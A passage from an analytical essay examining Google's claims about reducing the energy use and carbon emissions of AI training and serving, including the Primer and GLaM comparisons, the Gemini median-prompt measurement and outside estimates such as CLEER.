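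This was a reasonable defence in 2021, when large training runs used a small part of Google's capacity, but it is weaker now. Training runs still compete with each other for dedicated machines, and much language-model serving also uses accelerators. Google kept its TPU v5e chips 72% busier in January 2026 than in October 2024, so it has less idle capacity. A company can still reduce emissions by building its next data centre on a cleaner grid, but moving one job between two busy sites may only change which project gets credit for the cleaner power.

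The 2021 paper also argued that the remaining carbon from Google's training had zero impact, since the company bought enough renewable energy to match its annual consumption. That argument relies on annual matching, which Patterson criticised four years later.

### Waiting for cleaner hours

A company can also keep a job at the same site and run it when the electricity there is cleaner. Google's map of its sites shows that in 2020 its data centre in Chile had a high share of carbon-free energy from 6 a.m. to 8 p.m. but not at night, while the share in Iowa stayed high at night because the wind was still blowing.

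In 2020 Google introduced a system that delays non-urgent computing:

1. It forecasts the grid's carbon intensity for each hour of the next day.
2. It predicts how much work users will need at once and how much can wait.
3. It limits the capacity available for flexible work in the dirtier hours.
4. The delayed jobs run later, normally within a day.

Google's engineers reported that power use fell by only 1–2% in the hours with the highest carbon intensity. Most of a data centre's work cannot be delayed, and its machines still draw a lot of power when they are less busy.

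Delaying a long training run does little to reduce its emissions, because the run continues through hours of both cleaner and dirtier electricity. Jesse Dodge and colleagues tested this in 2022 with data from 16 cloud regions. For jobs shorter than half an hour, choosing the best start time within a day cut emissions by up to 80% in one region. For a language model with 6 billion parameters that would train for eight days, choosing the best start time cut emissions by less than 1.5% in every region.

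Pausing the run whenever the grid is dirty could save more, but it leaves expensive chips idle. Suppose embodied emissions make up a quarter of the run's total. Pausing for six hours a day makes the run last a third longer, which raises the run's share of the hardware's embodied emissions by a third. Operational emissions would have to fall by 11% to offset this, even if the paused machines used no power. The developer would also have to wait longer for the model or buy more chips.

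A 2024 study of 123 regions by Thanathorn Sukprasert and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts also found only modest savings from moving work to other times and places. Limits on spare capacity, delay and where jobs may run kept the practical savings far below the theoretical maximum. Simple scheduling rules achieved most of what was possible, and complicated ones added little. The researchers expect the benefit to shrink as grids become cleaner, because there will be fewer dirty hours and places to avoid.

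Choosing a region with clean electricity before a long run starts therefore cuts emissions more than rescheduling the run from hour to hour. Small experiments and other short jobs are better suited to waiting for cleaner electricity.

### Gas plants and the shortage of grid power

Since 2025, developers choosing sites have often given more weight to the availability of electricity than to its carbon intensity. A large data centre can need as much power as a city, and in many regions a new grid connection takes years. Developers have therefore looked for places where they can get power quickly, and many have turned to natural gas.

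Kitco reports that Meta and Amazon are commissioning gas capacity for new AI data centres. In 2025, Louisiana regulators allowed the utility Entergy to build three gas plants, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts, mainly to supply a Meta data centre. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines at its data centre while it waited for more power from the grid.

An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh, and the simpler turbines that companies can install quickly emit more. At that rate, generating the 1,287 MWh used to train GPT-3 would emit about 515 tonnes, only slightly less than on the average American grid in 2020. The same run would emit about 73 tonnes on French electricity. A developer who relies on gas therefore loses nearly all of the saving that Google attributes to location.

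How a company reports emissions from gas power depends on who owns the plant. If the data-centre company runs its own turbines, the emissions fall under Scope 1, and renewable-energy certificates cannot reduce them. If a utility owns the plant and sells the company electricity, the emissions fall under Scope 2. The company can then buy certificates from an existing wind farm elsewhere and report zero market-based emissions. Supporters of the revision want to stop this kind of arrangement. The proposed rules would require the wind power to be deliverable to the data centre and generated in the same hours that the data centre uses electricity.

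Trellis reports that fewer businesses signed wind and solar contracts in 2026, partly because demand from data-centre companies had raised prices and partly because buyers were waiting for the new accounting rules.

Clean sites were not typical even before the recent gas projects. The large American data centres that Guidi and colleagues studied used electricity with an average carbon intensity of about 560 grams per kWh, seven times the figure for Iowa after Google's purchases. Training a model at one of the cleanest sites can still cut its reported emissions by a factor of 5 to 10, but most American capacity is elsewhere, and a gas plant built for one data centre may run for decades.

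## The combined effect on training

According to Google's researchers, the four practices together can cut the energy used to train a model by a factor of up to 100 and the emissions by a factor of up to 1,000. Both figures come from multiplying the upper ends of the ranges that Patterson and colleagues gave in 2022. Multiplying the lower ends gives much smaller savings.

| Practice | Lower end | Upper end |
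|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 10 |
| Machine | 2 | 5 |
| Mechanization (data centre) | 1.4 | 2 |
| **Energy saving** | **14** | **100** |
| Map (location) | 5 | 10 |
| **Emissions saving** | **70** | **1,000** |

If the choice of model cuts energy use by a factor of 3, the low end of the range in Patterson's blog post, the smallest combined reductions are about 8-fold for energy and 42-fold for emissions. A developer can cut energy use 100-fold only by starting with a wasteful model on an unsuitable chip in an inefficient, half-empty data centre.

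### From the Transformer to Primer

Google supports the headline figures with worked examples. The first, from Patterson and colleagues in 2021, starts with a Transformer for translation that trains on eight P100s in an average American data centre. The improvements follow one after another:

1. At the start, training takes 316 kWh and emits 136 kg of CO2e.
2. Moving the job to Google's Iowa data centre cuts the PUE from 1.59 to 1.11 and the energy to 221 kWh.
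3. Switching to the Evolved Transformer, which gives equally good translations, cuts it to 185 kWh.
4. Replacing the P100s with TPU v2 chips cuts it to 30 kWh.
5. With Iowa's carbon intensity of 0.080 kg per kWh after Google's clean-energy purchases, those 30 kWh emit 2.4 kg.

Emissions fall 57-fold in total, but energy use falls only 10.5-fold. Without the clean-energy purchases, the last step would raise emissions slightly, because Iowa's grid is dirtier than the American average. The run would then emit 14.3 kg, a 9.5-fold reduction in total.

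The 2022 paper extends the example by two years, to Primer on TPU v4 chips. The table breaks down each result.

| | 2021 paper | 2022 paper, to 2019 | 2022 paper, to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Evolved Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Primer |
| New chip | TPU v2 | TPU v2 | TPU v4 |
| Saving from the model | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Saving from the chip | 6.2 | 5.7 | 13.7 |
| Saving from the data centre | 1.4 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
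| **Energy saving** | **10.5** | **about 11** | **83** |
| Saving from cleaner electricity | 5.4 | about 6 | 9 |
| **Emissions saving** | **57** | **65** | **747** |

The first two columns describe the same improvement, from a Transformer on P100s to an Evolved Transformer on TPU v2s. The saving grew from 57 to 65 mainly because the researchers assumed more carbon-intensive electricity for the starting point. In 2021 they used the American average of 0.429 kg per kWh, and in 2022 they used 0.488, which Patterson's blog post describes as consistent with the worldwide average.

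The 83-fold energy saving is close to the headline figure of 100, but the chip contributed far more than the stated factor of 2 to 5, and the model slightly less than the stated 5 to 10. If the chip had contributed a factor of 5, the top of its range, the total savings would be about 30-fold for energy and 270-fold for emissions.

The ninefold saving from cleaner electricity is hard to reconcile with Google's other figures. It implies a carbon intensity of about 0.054 kg per kWh at the Oklahoma data centre named in the blog post, but the figure was 0.088 when Google trained GLaM in Oklahoma in August and September 2021. At that level, cleaner electricity would cut emissions by a factor of 5.5, and the total reduction would be a factor of about 460. The ninefold figure may be based on a different month or an annual average.

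The 747-fold saving was also calculated, not measured by comparing two training runs. Patterson and colleagues call their starting point a "modeled estimate". Primer's factor of 4.2 comes from language models with about 540 million parameters, but the calculation applies it to a translation model less than half that size. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Level Out* (Liang, So and colleagues, 2022) is another version of the same paper's abstract. It gives savings of 650 times over four years and 40 times over one year for the two examples, while the published paper gives 747 and 14.

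### GPT-3 and GLaM

Google's second example compares two large models that companies actually trained. GPT-3 emitted an estimated 552 tonnes, and GLaM, Google's mixture-of-experts model, emitted 40.2 tonnes about 18 months later. The 14-fold difference has two parts:

- GLaM used 456 MWh and GPT-3 used 1,287 MWh, a factor of 2.8.
- GLaM's electricity had a carbon intensity of 0.088 kg per kWh and GPT-3's had an assumed 0.429, a factor of 4.9.

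Most of the reduction therefore comes from cleaner electricity. At Google's Oklahoma figure of 0.088 kg per kWh, GPT-3 would have emitted 113 tonnes with no change to its model or chips, while GLaM would have emitted 196 tonnes at the American average. By these figures, moving GPT-3 to Oklahoma would have cut emissions more than replacing it with GLaM on newer chips, although only Google's figure includes credit for clean-energy purchases.

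The 2.8-fold energy saving came almost entirely from newer chips and software rather than from GLaM's sparse design. Based on figures from Du and colleagues, GLaM's TPU v4s used roughly 4.5 joules per trillion operations, compared with 13 for GPT-3's V100s. Including its share of the server's power, each TPU v4 drew 326 watts and each V100 drew 330, so the TPU v4s saved energy by finishing the work sooner.

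GLaM also performs better than GPT-3, so the saving at equal quality is more than 14-fold. Patterson and colleagues note that training GLaM only until it matched GPT-3 would have halved its time, energy and emissions. Du and colleagues put the emissions of that shorter run at 18.7 tonnes, about one-thirtieth of GPT-3's.

Of Google's two examples, this is the better guide to large models, even though the carbon intensity for GPT-3 is only a national average.

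### Who would start from Google's baseline?

The P100 was a realistic choice in 2017. Google's researchers trained the original Transformer on eight P100s for three and a half days. But they presumably used one of Google's data centres, which had little overhead to remove. Without the data-centre factor, the 747-fold saving becomes about 515-fold.

The P100 was a poor choice for anyone training a large language model in 2021, when Google published Primer. Strubell and colleagues had used it for their 2019 estimate, and Google adopted the same baseline. Patterson and colleagues point out that the much faster V100 was already available in 2019. Judging by GPT-3 and GLaM, replacing a V100 with a TPU v4 cuts energy use by a factor of about 2.9, compared with 13.7 for replacing a P100. With the V100 as the baseline and everything else unchanged, the Primer example would cut energy use by a factor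 of about 18 and emissions by a factor of about 160.

A well-informed developer in 2021 would have had even less to gain, having already rented V100s from a large cloud company and used the improved version of T5, which Primer beat by a factor of about 2 at high quality. Moving to Primer on TPU v4s would have cut energy use by a factor of about 6. Also moving the training from a site with average American electricity to Oklahoma would have brought the total cut in reported emissions to a factor of about 28.

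Measuring from a baseline that few developers would choose can inflate a saving. In their 2021 paper, Patterson and colleagues imagined training the translation Transformer on a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with about 100,000 ordinary processor cores. This might use 75 MWh and emit 32 tonnes, about 10,000 times as much as training it on Google's TPU v2s. They gave the example to warn against judging machine learning by hypothetical cases.

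The models in the first example are also tiny by current standards. The translation Transformer has 210 million parameters, and GPT-3 has more than 800 times as many. Training the Transformer on P100s emits about a ninth as much as one passenger's return flight between San Francisco and New York. The 57-fold reduction therefore saves only 133 kg, whereas the 14-fold reduction from GPT-3 to GLaM saves about 512 tonnes.

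Savings measured on a small model may not carry over to a large one. The translation model needs only eight chips, while a large model runs on thousands, which use time and energy to exchange data. The saving depends partly on how well the chips and their network handle this traffic, and a test on eight chips provides little information about that.

### What a developer can still save

Most large developers already follow at least some of the practices. The table estimates the savings still available to a company that trains on recent GPUs in a data centre with a PUE of about 1.1. It uses the savings found earlier for mixture-of-experts models (4 to 6 times at equal quality) and for a new generation of chips (about 1.5 times).

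| Starting point | Model | Chips | Energy saving | Electricity | Emissions saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, average grid | 4–6 | 1.5 | 6–9 | 5–10 | 30–90 |
| Mixture-of-experts model, average grid | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5–10 | 7.5–15 |
| Mixture-of-experts model, clean site | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

A company in the last row has already made nearly all the savings Google describes. It can improve further only as researchers develop better models and chips, so its later savings will come gradually.

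The savings in the first two rows depend heavily on whether the company can get enough power at a clean site.

Google's expectations became more modest in 2022. In the slides for a September talk, *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning*, Patterson (2022) recommended that researchers keep developing more efficient models and chips, and put the gain at 2 to 4 times for each. Combined with a gain of 1.4 times from the data centre, these would reduce energy use by a factor of 6 to 22. A further gain of 5 to 10 times from location would bring the reduction in emissions to a factor of 28 to 224. An earlier slide repeats the figures of 100 and 1,000.

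### Experiments and failed runs

All these comparisons leave out the experiments and failed runs before the final training run. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues suggested that researchers might find a rule of thumb for estimating total emissions from those of the final run. They argued that developers cannot repeat a month-long training run many times and probably experiment on smaller tasks. In the one project they cited, an automated search for image-recognition models, exploration took about as much computation as the final training.

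The energy reported for a final training run can leave out a lot of other training. The 456 MWh reported for GLaM, for example, excludes ten other versions that Du and colleagues trained to study the design. Most were small, but one was a dense model with 137 billion parameters, which needs about 1.5 times as many operations per token as GLaM.

The first detailed measurements for language models came from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its OLMo models with their training data and code. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) counted 813 development runs for a series of models with up to 13 billion active parameters. The development runs emitted 159 tonnes, about half as much as the final runs, which emitted 312 tonnes. Manufacturing the hardware emitted an estimated 22 tonnes. About 70% of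 development went into experiments with the two largest sizes, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The total of 493 tonnes is a lower bound because the researchers measured only the power used by the GPUs, not by the rest of each server. They also counted zero emissions for one 7-billion-parameter model because it was trained on a hydro-powered supercomputer in Finland. At the carbon intensity of the institute's main data centre in Texas, that model would have added about 49 tonnes to the final runs.

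The share was far higher for the institute's next generation, Olmo 3, which has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, give this breakdown:

| | Emissions (tonnes of CO2e) |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 |
| Development | 2,757 |
| Generating artificial training data | 675 |
| Manufacture of hardware | 172 |
| **Total** | **4,251** |

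Development emitted more than four times as much carbon as the final training runs, and producing the artificial training data emitted slightly more than those runs. A footprint that counted only the final runs would include 15% of the total.

The paper reports that development's share of computation rose from about 50% in the 2025 study to 82%. The real increase is larger, from about a third to 82%, because the 50% was a proportion of the final runs' impact rather than of development and final runs together.

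Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to a longer training process. After the main training on general text, the Olmo 3 models were trained further on selected data, long documents, example answers, people's or models' preferences between answers, and problems with checkable solutions. Each stage has its own settings and data to test. Experiments took 68.5% of GPU-hours in the main training stage but over 91% in every later stage.

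Reasoning models increase the energy used in these later stages. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning version generated attempts averaging over 10,000 tokens. Its specialised training used 98 MWh, 17 times as much as for the version that answers directly. Generating the attempts took 87% of that energy, while the GPUs that adjusted the model's parameters were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for new attempts. The main training run of the same model used far more energy, at 1,423 MWh.

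Olmo 3 may not be typical, because a research institute may experiment more than a company that already has a reliable recipe. But financial data from three companies also suggest that final training runs take a minority of spending on research computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the share was about 10% at OpenAI in 2024. For two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate 12% and 23%.

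Spending is an imperfect measure of energy use. A rented GPU costs the same when idle between experiments but draws less power, so final runs probably account for a larger share of energy than of money. Some of the spending is also on basic research that may benefit several later models, so it is hard to assign to any one of them. The estimates are rough because they rely on assumed prices and GPU speeds.

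Leaving out development makes every footprint estimate too low, but it does not necessarily distort the percentage saved. If two developers both use four times as much energy on experiments as on the final run, the ratio between their totals is the same as the ratio between their final runs. Better chips and data centres and cleaner electricity also reduce emissions from experiments.

The ratio changes if experiments add proportionally more to one model's emissions than to the other's. If GPT-3's experiments had emitted half as much as its final run, as in the 2025 study, and GLaM's had emitted 4.3 times as much as its final run, as for Olmo 3, the totals would be 828 and 213 tonnes. GPT-3's total would then be about 4 times GLaM's, instead of 14 times. With the proportions reversed, it would be nearly 50 times GLaM's. The two models date from about the same period, so their proportions probably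 differed less than this, but neither company published the emissions of its experiments.

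## The combined effect on serving

In August 2025 Google published the first detailed measurement of the energy use and emissions of a chatbot in everyday commercial use. Elsworth and colleagues reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh of electricity in May 2025, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds, and emitted 0.03 grams of CO2e. Energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, and emissions 44-fold. The 0.24 Wh comes from metered electricity, but the size of the reductions depends heavily on how Google defines a median prompt.

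### What Google metered

Earlier estimates of a prompt's energy started from chip specifications or from tests on a few machines. Google instead took readings from the power supplies of the machines that run Gemini. Each machine has a set of accelerators and a host, meaning the ordinary processor and memory that direct them. The calculation works like this:

1. Google lists every language model behind the assistant, including those that classify, rank and route prompts.
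2. It identifies the machines assigned to each model and records their average power for each hour.
3. It multiplies the power by the time the machines were assigned to the model, counting idle time at idle power, and adds the site's overhead using its PUE.
4. It divides the energy by the number of prompts over the same period, which is at least a day.

For the median prompt, the energy divides up as follows:

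| Component | Energy (Wh) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Host processors and memory at work | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 | 8% |

The total energy is about 1.7 times what the accelerators use. This ratio helps in interpreting other studies, many of which measure only the GPUs' energy. MIT Technology Review, for example, doubled such measurements to account for the other energy used. But 1.7 is Google's ratio and reflects its efficient data centres. At the industry-average PUE of 1.58, the same machines would need about 0.35 Wh per prompt, or 2.5 times the accelerators' energy.

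Google left out users' devices and the networks outside its data centres because it does not control them. It also left out the network inside its data centres, which it considers negligible for a text prompt, though it gives no figure. Google excluded training and data storage too.

### Why a narrower count gives 0.10 Wh

Elsworth and colleagues also estimated Gemini's energy use by the methods of earlier studies, which gave 0.10 Wh per prompt. Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, say this figure comes from counting only active TPUs and GPUs. That explains only part of the difference, because accelerators use 0.14 Wh per prompt across all of Google's data centres.

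The lower figure, 0.10 Wh, also covers only the most efficient tenth of the data centres, ranked by energy per prompt. Google chose them to imitate a benchmark test, which usually keeps its chips busy. The higher figure, 0.24 Wh, is 2.4 times as large. The equipment left out accounts for a factor of 1.7 and the choice of sites for a factor of 1.4.

With all equipment included, a prompt takes about 0.17 Wh in Google's most efficient data centres, nearly 30% less than the company average. Google attributes the difference to busier machines. If that explanation is right, the company could still save a good deal of energy by keeping the machines at its other sites as busy as those at its best ones.

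### How 33-fold became 44-fold

According to Elsworth and colleagues, better models cut energy per prompt by a factor of 23 and better utilisation by a factor of 1.4. Together these make about 32, which matches the reported 33 after rounding. The further steps from energy to emissions can be reconstructed from the published reductions:

| | May 2024 | May 2025 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per prompt (Wh) | about 7.9 | 0.24 | 33 times |
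| Carbon intensity, market-based (g per kWh) | 135 | 94 | 1.4 times |
| Emissions from electricity (g) | about 1.1 | 0.023 | 47 times |
| Scope 1 and embodied emissions (g) | about 0.36 | 0.010 | 36 times |
| **Total emissions (g)** | **about 1.4** | **0.033** | **44 times** |

Embodied emissions per prompt fell because each prompt used the machines for less time and so accounted for a smaller share of the emissions from manufacturing them. They fell by less than emissions from electricity, which fell 47-fold, so the total reduction was 44-fold.

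The carbon intensities are averages for all Google's data centres in the previous calendar year, so they do not reflect where or when Gemini answered its prompts. About half of the drop from 135 to 94 grams came from cleaner local grids or a shift towards cleaner sites, which lowered the location-based figure from 366 to 345 grams. The other half came from an increase in the deduction for clean-energy purchases, from 231 to 251 grams.

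The factor of 23 for better models is the largest and the least explained. Google lists many techniques that contributed but gives no measured saving for any of them over the year. Some items on the list go back too far to explain a change between 2024 and 2025. They include the Transformer, which dates from 2017, and a 30-fold improvement in chip efficiency since Google's first publicly available TPU, which *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* dates to 2018. The one-year result has no separate factor for newer chips.

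### The same prompt with location-based accounting

Without credit for Google's clean-energy purchases, using 0.24 Wh of electricity at 345 grams of CO2e per kWh emits 0.083 grams. Adding 0.010 grams for Scope 1 and embodied emissions gives about 0.09 grams, nearly three times the published 0.03 grams.

Location-based accounting also gives a smaller improvement over the year, about 35-fold instead of 44-fold, because carbon intensity measured this way fell by only 6%. Most of Google's reported reduction therefore does not depend on the accounting method.

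Elsworth and colleagues followed the GHG Protocol's market-based rules and also published the location-based carbon intensity, so anyone can do this calculation. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, accepts the market-based method for a company-wide average but would have liked to see location-based emissions too, because they show local effects and would protect Google from accusations of hiding emissions.

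### What a "median prompt" means

A median normally means the middle value, so readers might expect Google to have measured millions of prompts, put them in order and picked the one in the middle. It did something else:

1. For each model, Google calculates the average energy per prompt on a given day.
2. It ranks the models from the lowest average to the highest.
3. It counts prompts along this list until it has covered half of the day's total.
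4. The average for the model it has reached becomes that day's median.

Google then takes the median for the month. Elsworth and colleagues prefer the median to the mean because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. These prompts go to models with low utilisation or need very many tokens, and their energy use varies a lot over time. The mean would therefore not represent a typical user.

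This is a reasonable way to describe typical use, but it can exaggerate changes over time. Suppose an assistant has a small model that uses 0.2 Wh per prompt, a large one that uses 2 Wh and a reasoning model that uses 10 Wh. In the second year, a tenth of all prompts move from the large model to the small one. In the third year, the reasoning model's energy use rises to 20 Wh per prompt.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
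|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to the small model | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| Prompts to the large model | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Prompts to the reasoning model | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Median by Google's method (Wh)** | **2.0** | **0.2** | **0.2** |
| **Average (Wh)** | **1.59** | **1.41** | **1.91** |

The median falls tenfold in the second year, although no model has become more efficient. The service uses only 11% less energy for the same number of prompts. In the third year, total energy rises above its starting level, but the median does not change.

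Long requests affect Google's figure only if they raise the average of the model in the middle. If Google sends them to a separate reasoning model, their energy does not count, however large it is. It is unclear how Google counts the energy of the small models that classify and route prompts, since several models may handle the same prompt.

Microsoft's *Energy use of AI inference* puts the median energy use of an ordinary query at 0.31 Wh, but estimates that a billion such queries a day would need 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh each. Part of the difference is a 31% allowance for idle capacity, spare machines and networking. The rest is because a minority of queries get long answers, which raises the average to about 1.8 times the median.

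The effect is stronger with reasoning. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates that if one query in ten is long, the total is 1.7 GWh, or an average of 1.7 Wh per query. The long queries then use about 60% of the energy, but the median query is still an ordinary one. Multiplying Google's median of 0.24 Wh by the number of Gemini prompts could therefore greatly underestimate their total energy use. The calculation needs the average, which Google has not published.

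### A high starting point

If 0.24 Wh is 33 times less than a year before, the median prompt in May 2024 used about 8 Wh, which is surprisingly high. Luccioni and colleagues measured 4 Wh for BLOOM when it answered requests one at a time, and the AI Energy Score measured 1.72 Wh for a 70-billion-parameter Llama under similarly wasteful conditions. The Microsoft researchers estimate only 3.91 Wh for a long reasoning query to a very large model.

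One possible explanation is that Google served most prompts in 2024 with a very large model on poorly used machines, and has since improved both. Another is that a smaller model, such as one of the distilled Flash versions, began serving the median prompt during the year, as in the example. Both may well have happened. Vahdat and Dean write that answers improved over the period. If a smaller model does the same job, replacing the larger one is a genuine saving.

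Nobody outside Google can tell how much the average energy per prompt fell across the whole service. Google could settle this by publishing the average for May 2024 and May 2025, together with each model's share of prompts. Until then, the 33-fold reduction is best read as the change for whichever model served the median prompt, and the average improvement could be much smaller.

### What the critics say is missing

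Mytton welcomes the study as the first to break down the energy use of a real AI service, but lists several gaps. Google does not define a prompt precisely or give energy per token. It also publishes no percentiles, which would show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. They would answer much of the criticism of the median without requiring Google to reveal the size of its models.

The measurement covers only text prompts to the Gemini apps. It excludes images and video, the AI answers in Google Search, and the models that Google rents to other companies through its cloud. Mytton also asks whether it covers data centres that other companies operate for Google, such as the one behind its London cloud region.

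Elsworth and colleagues deliberately studied only serving and left training for later work. Mytton and ITPro's *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy* both criticized the exclusion of training. Mytton believes training has so far used most of the energy, but at Google inference already used the larger share in 2019–2021.

ITPro's comparison with a basic web search is weak evidence that a prompt uses little energy. The usual figure of 0.3 Wh per search comes from a 2009 Google statement, and the Microsoft researchers think it is probably too high for searches today.

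Google's water figure covers less than its energy figure. The 0.26 millilitres per prompt, about five drops, includes water that evaporates in cooling the data centre but not water used by power stations. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports researchers' objection that the figure is far higher once power stations are included. Elsworth and colleagues contrast their result with the 45 millilitres that Mistral reported for a 400-token answer, but Mistral's figure comes from a life-cycle assessment, so some of the 170-fold difference reflects what each company counted.

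The Decoder objects to per-prompt figures because almost nobody sends just one prompt and the environmental impact comes from billions of them. This is a fair criticism of comparing a prompt to nine seconds of television, but energy per prompt is still useful for judging whether a service has become more efficient.

Vahdat and Dean state in a footnote that no independent third party has verified the data or the claims.

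### OpenAI's figure and the outside estimates

Before 2025, the usual figure for the energy use of a ChatGPT prompt was about 3 Wh, which Alex de Vries estimated in 2023 from the specifications of older chips. In 2025, estimates from several sources were about a tenth of that.

| Source | Energy (Wh) | How they got it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 | Metered in commercial use | Machines, idle reserve and data-centre overhead |
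| Sam Altman of OpenAI | 0.34 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 | Calculated from an assumed model size | A 500-token answer from GPT-4o |
| Microsoft researchers | 0.31 | Simulated from published speeds of open models | Whole servers and data-centre overhead, without idle reserve |

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that an "average" ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. He did not say which models or equipment the figure covered, or how long the answers were. Experts quoted in Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* objected that nobody knows what an average query is. Sasha Luccioni said a rigorous answer would be a range.

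According to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, the older estimate was too high because it assumed longer answers than people usually get and because models and chips have become more efficient since early 2023. Epoch AI's own estimate assumes that GPT-4o has about 100 billion active parameters and runs on H100s. OpenAI has not confirmed the model's size, and a different size would change the estimate.

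The Microsoft researchers simulated open models with at least 200 billion parameters so they wouldn't have to guess the details of secret ones. They calculated the energy per answer by dividing a server's power by the number of tokens it generates per second, then multiplying by the length of the answer and the PUE. For example, a server with eight H100s draws about 7.1 kilowatts under load. If it generates 2,300 tokens per second across all users and the PUE is 1.2, each token takes 3.7 joules and a 300-token answer takes 0.31 Wh.

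In 10,000 repeats of the calculation with different answer lengths, power levels and PUEs, half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh, so even ordinary queries can differ widely from the median. The speeds used in the calculation come from NVIDIA's tests of fully loaded servers. A server that drew the same power but generated tokens half as fast would use 0.62 Wh for the same answer.

A prompt with a short text answer probably used a few tenths of a watt-hour in 2025, because Google's metered figure and two different kinds of calculation agree to within about 30%. However, the four figures are not independent measurements of the same thing, and only Google's was metered on a commercial service. Estimates ten times higher mostly describe old hardware or machines that handle one request at a time.

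Unusually demanding requests may use much more energy. *How much energy does AI really use?* (Peters, 2025) mentions an outside estimate of up to 40 Wh for a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5, about 170 times Google's median. That estimate is an upper limit made without internal data from OpenAI, so it is of little use for estimating the energy used by ordinary questions.

### How much more could companies save?

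The Microsoft study also estimates how much energy companies could save with methods that are already in use or nearly ready. It calculates the saving from each group of methods separately, starting from the 0.31 Wh that an ordinary query uses.

| Where the saving comes from | Range of savings | Median energy afterwards (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.5–10 times | 0.08 |
| Serving software and routing | 1.5–5 times | 0.11 |
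| Chips and data centres | 1.5–2.5 times | 0.16 |

The researchers estimate a combined saving of 8 to 20 times by multiplying moderate values for each method. Multiplying the upper ends would give 125 times, but they reject that calculation because the methods overlap and companies have to make compromises when they use them. Their approach is more careful than the one behind Google's 1,000-fold claim for training.

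Even so, the saving of 8 to 20 times is a forecast based on other people's results, some of which are poorly supported. For example, the researchers cite Google's Gemini study for savings of 5 to 10 times from distillation, but that study gives no separate figure for distillation. The forecast is also relative to a large model running on H100s with 8-bit numbers and ordinary batching. Google was already using many of the methods when it measured 0.24 Wh, so a company in its position has less left to gain.

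### The CLEER estimates of 2026

In September 2026 Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company that Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov founded, published estimates for many commercial models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It calls the method CLEER, short for Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range:

1. The researchers measured the energy use of more than 20 open models, with different chips, batch sizes and serving software.
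2. They matched each commercial model to open models that write at a similar speed.
3. They estimated the commercial model's energy from what the similar open models used.

The tests covered over 2,400 runs and 425 million tokens. The second step is weak because a company can make a model write faster either by using smaller batches, which raises the energy per token, or by improving the software, which lowers it, so two models with the same speed can use quite different amounts of energy. Saporiti (2026), in *Energia, quanto consuma l'intelligenza artificiale?*, stresses that the results are estimates and notes that they did not yet cover OpenAI's GPT-6 or Google's Gemini 4.

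Estimated energy use for the same task varies by a factor of more than 30 between models. The companies' most capable models use nearly four times as much energy on average as their lighter ones. A typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model, and a heavy agent session uses over 100 times as much. Price is an imperfect guide to energy use, since the cheaper model had the higher estimate in about a fifth of comparisons.

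CLEER is not an independent check on Google's measurement. No available tool lets outsiders measure TPU energy directly, so CLEER bases its Gemini estimates on the accelerator energy that Google published.

The emissions estimates include the host, idle capacity, cooling, hardware manufacture and data-centre construction, but the default settings are much less favourable than Google's. They assume a PUE of 1.45 and electricity from gas generators at the data centre, at 640 grams per kWh. With those settings, Google's median prompt would use 0.32 Wh including overhead and emit about 0.21 grams, over six times Google's emissions figure for the same computing work. Unless users change both settings, the estimates will be too high for a company that runs efficient data centres on a cleaner grid.

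CLEER also found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. This is compatible with Google's 33-fold improvement in one year because the two results measure different things. CLEER compares models on the same number of tokens, and a new model may be larger than the one before it. Google's figure is for the model that serves the median prompt, and that model can become smaller while the company's best models grow.

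### No newer measurement

Google's measurement remains the most recent detailed figure from a large AI company. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published a comparison of its models' energy use. Gamazaychikov told the site that companies that dispute the CLEER estimates should prove them wrong with data.

In July 2026, Google's sustainability pages still compared May 2024 with May 2025. At the end of October, *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) still relied on the 2025 figures from Google, OpenAI and Epoch AI for the energy used by an ordinary answer. Google has since introduced Gemini 4, and people increasingly use reasoning models and agents, so a median from May 2025 is a poor guide to how much energy the assistant uses now.

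## The forecast of shrinking emissions and what followed

In 2022 Patterson and colleagues predicted that the carbon footprint of training would "at first plateau and then shrink" before the end of the decade if the whole field adopted Google's four practices. The forecast covered training for all machine learning, but not serving.

Electricity use at the largest technology companies has risen steeply since then. Google used 15.4 TWh of energy in 2020 and 43.6 TWh of electricity in 2025. The forecast period has four years left, but the later figures suggest a trend opposite to the one predicted.

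### A steady share of a growing total

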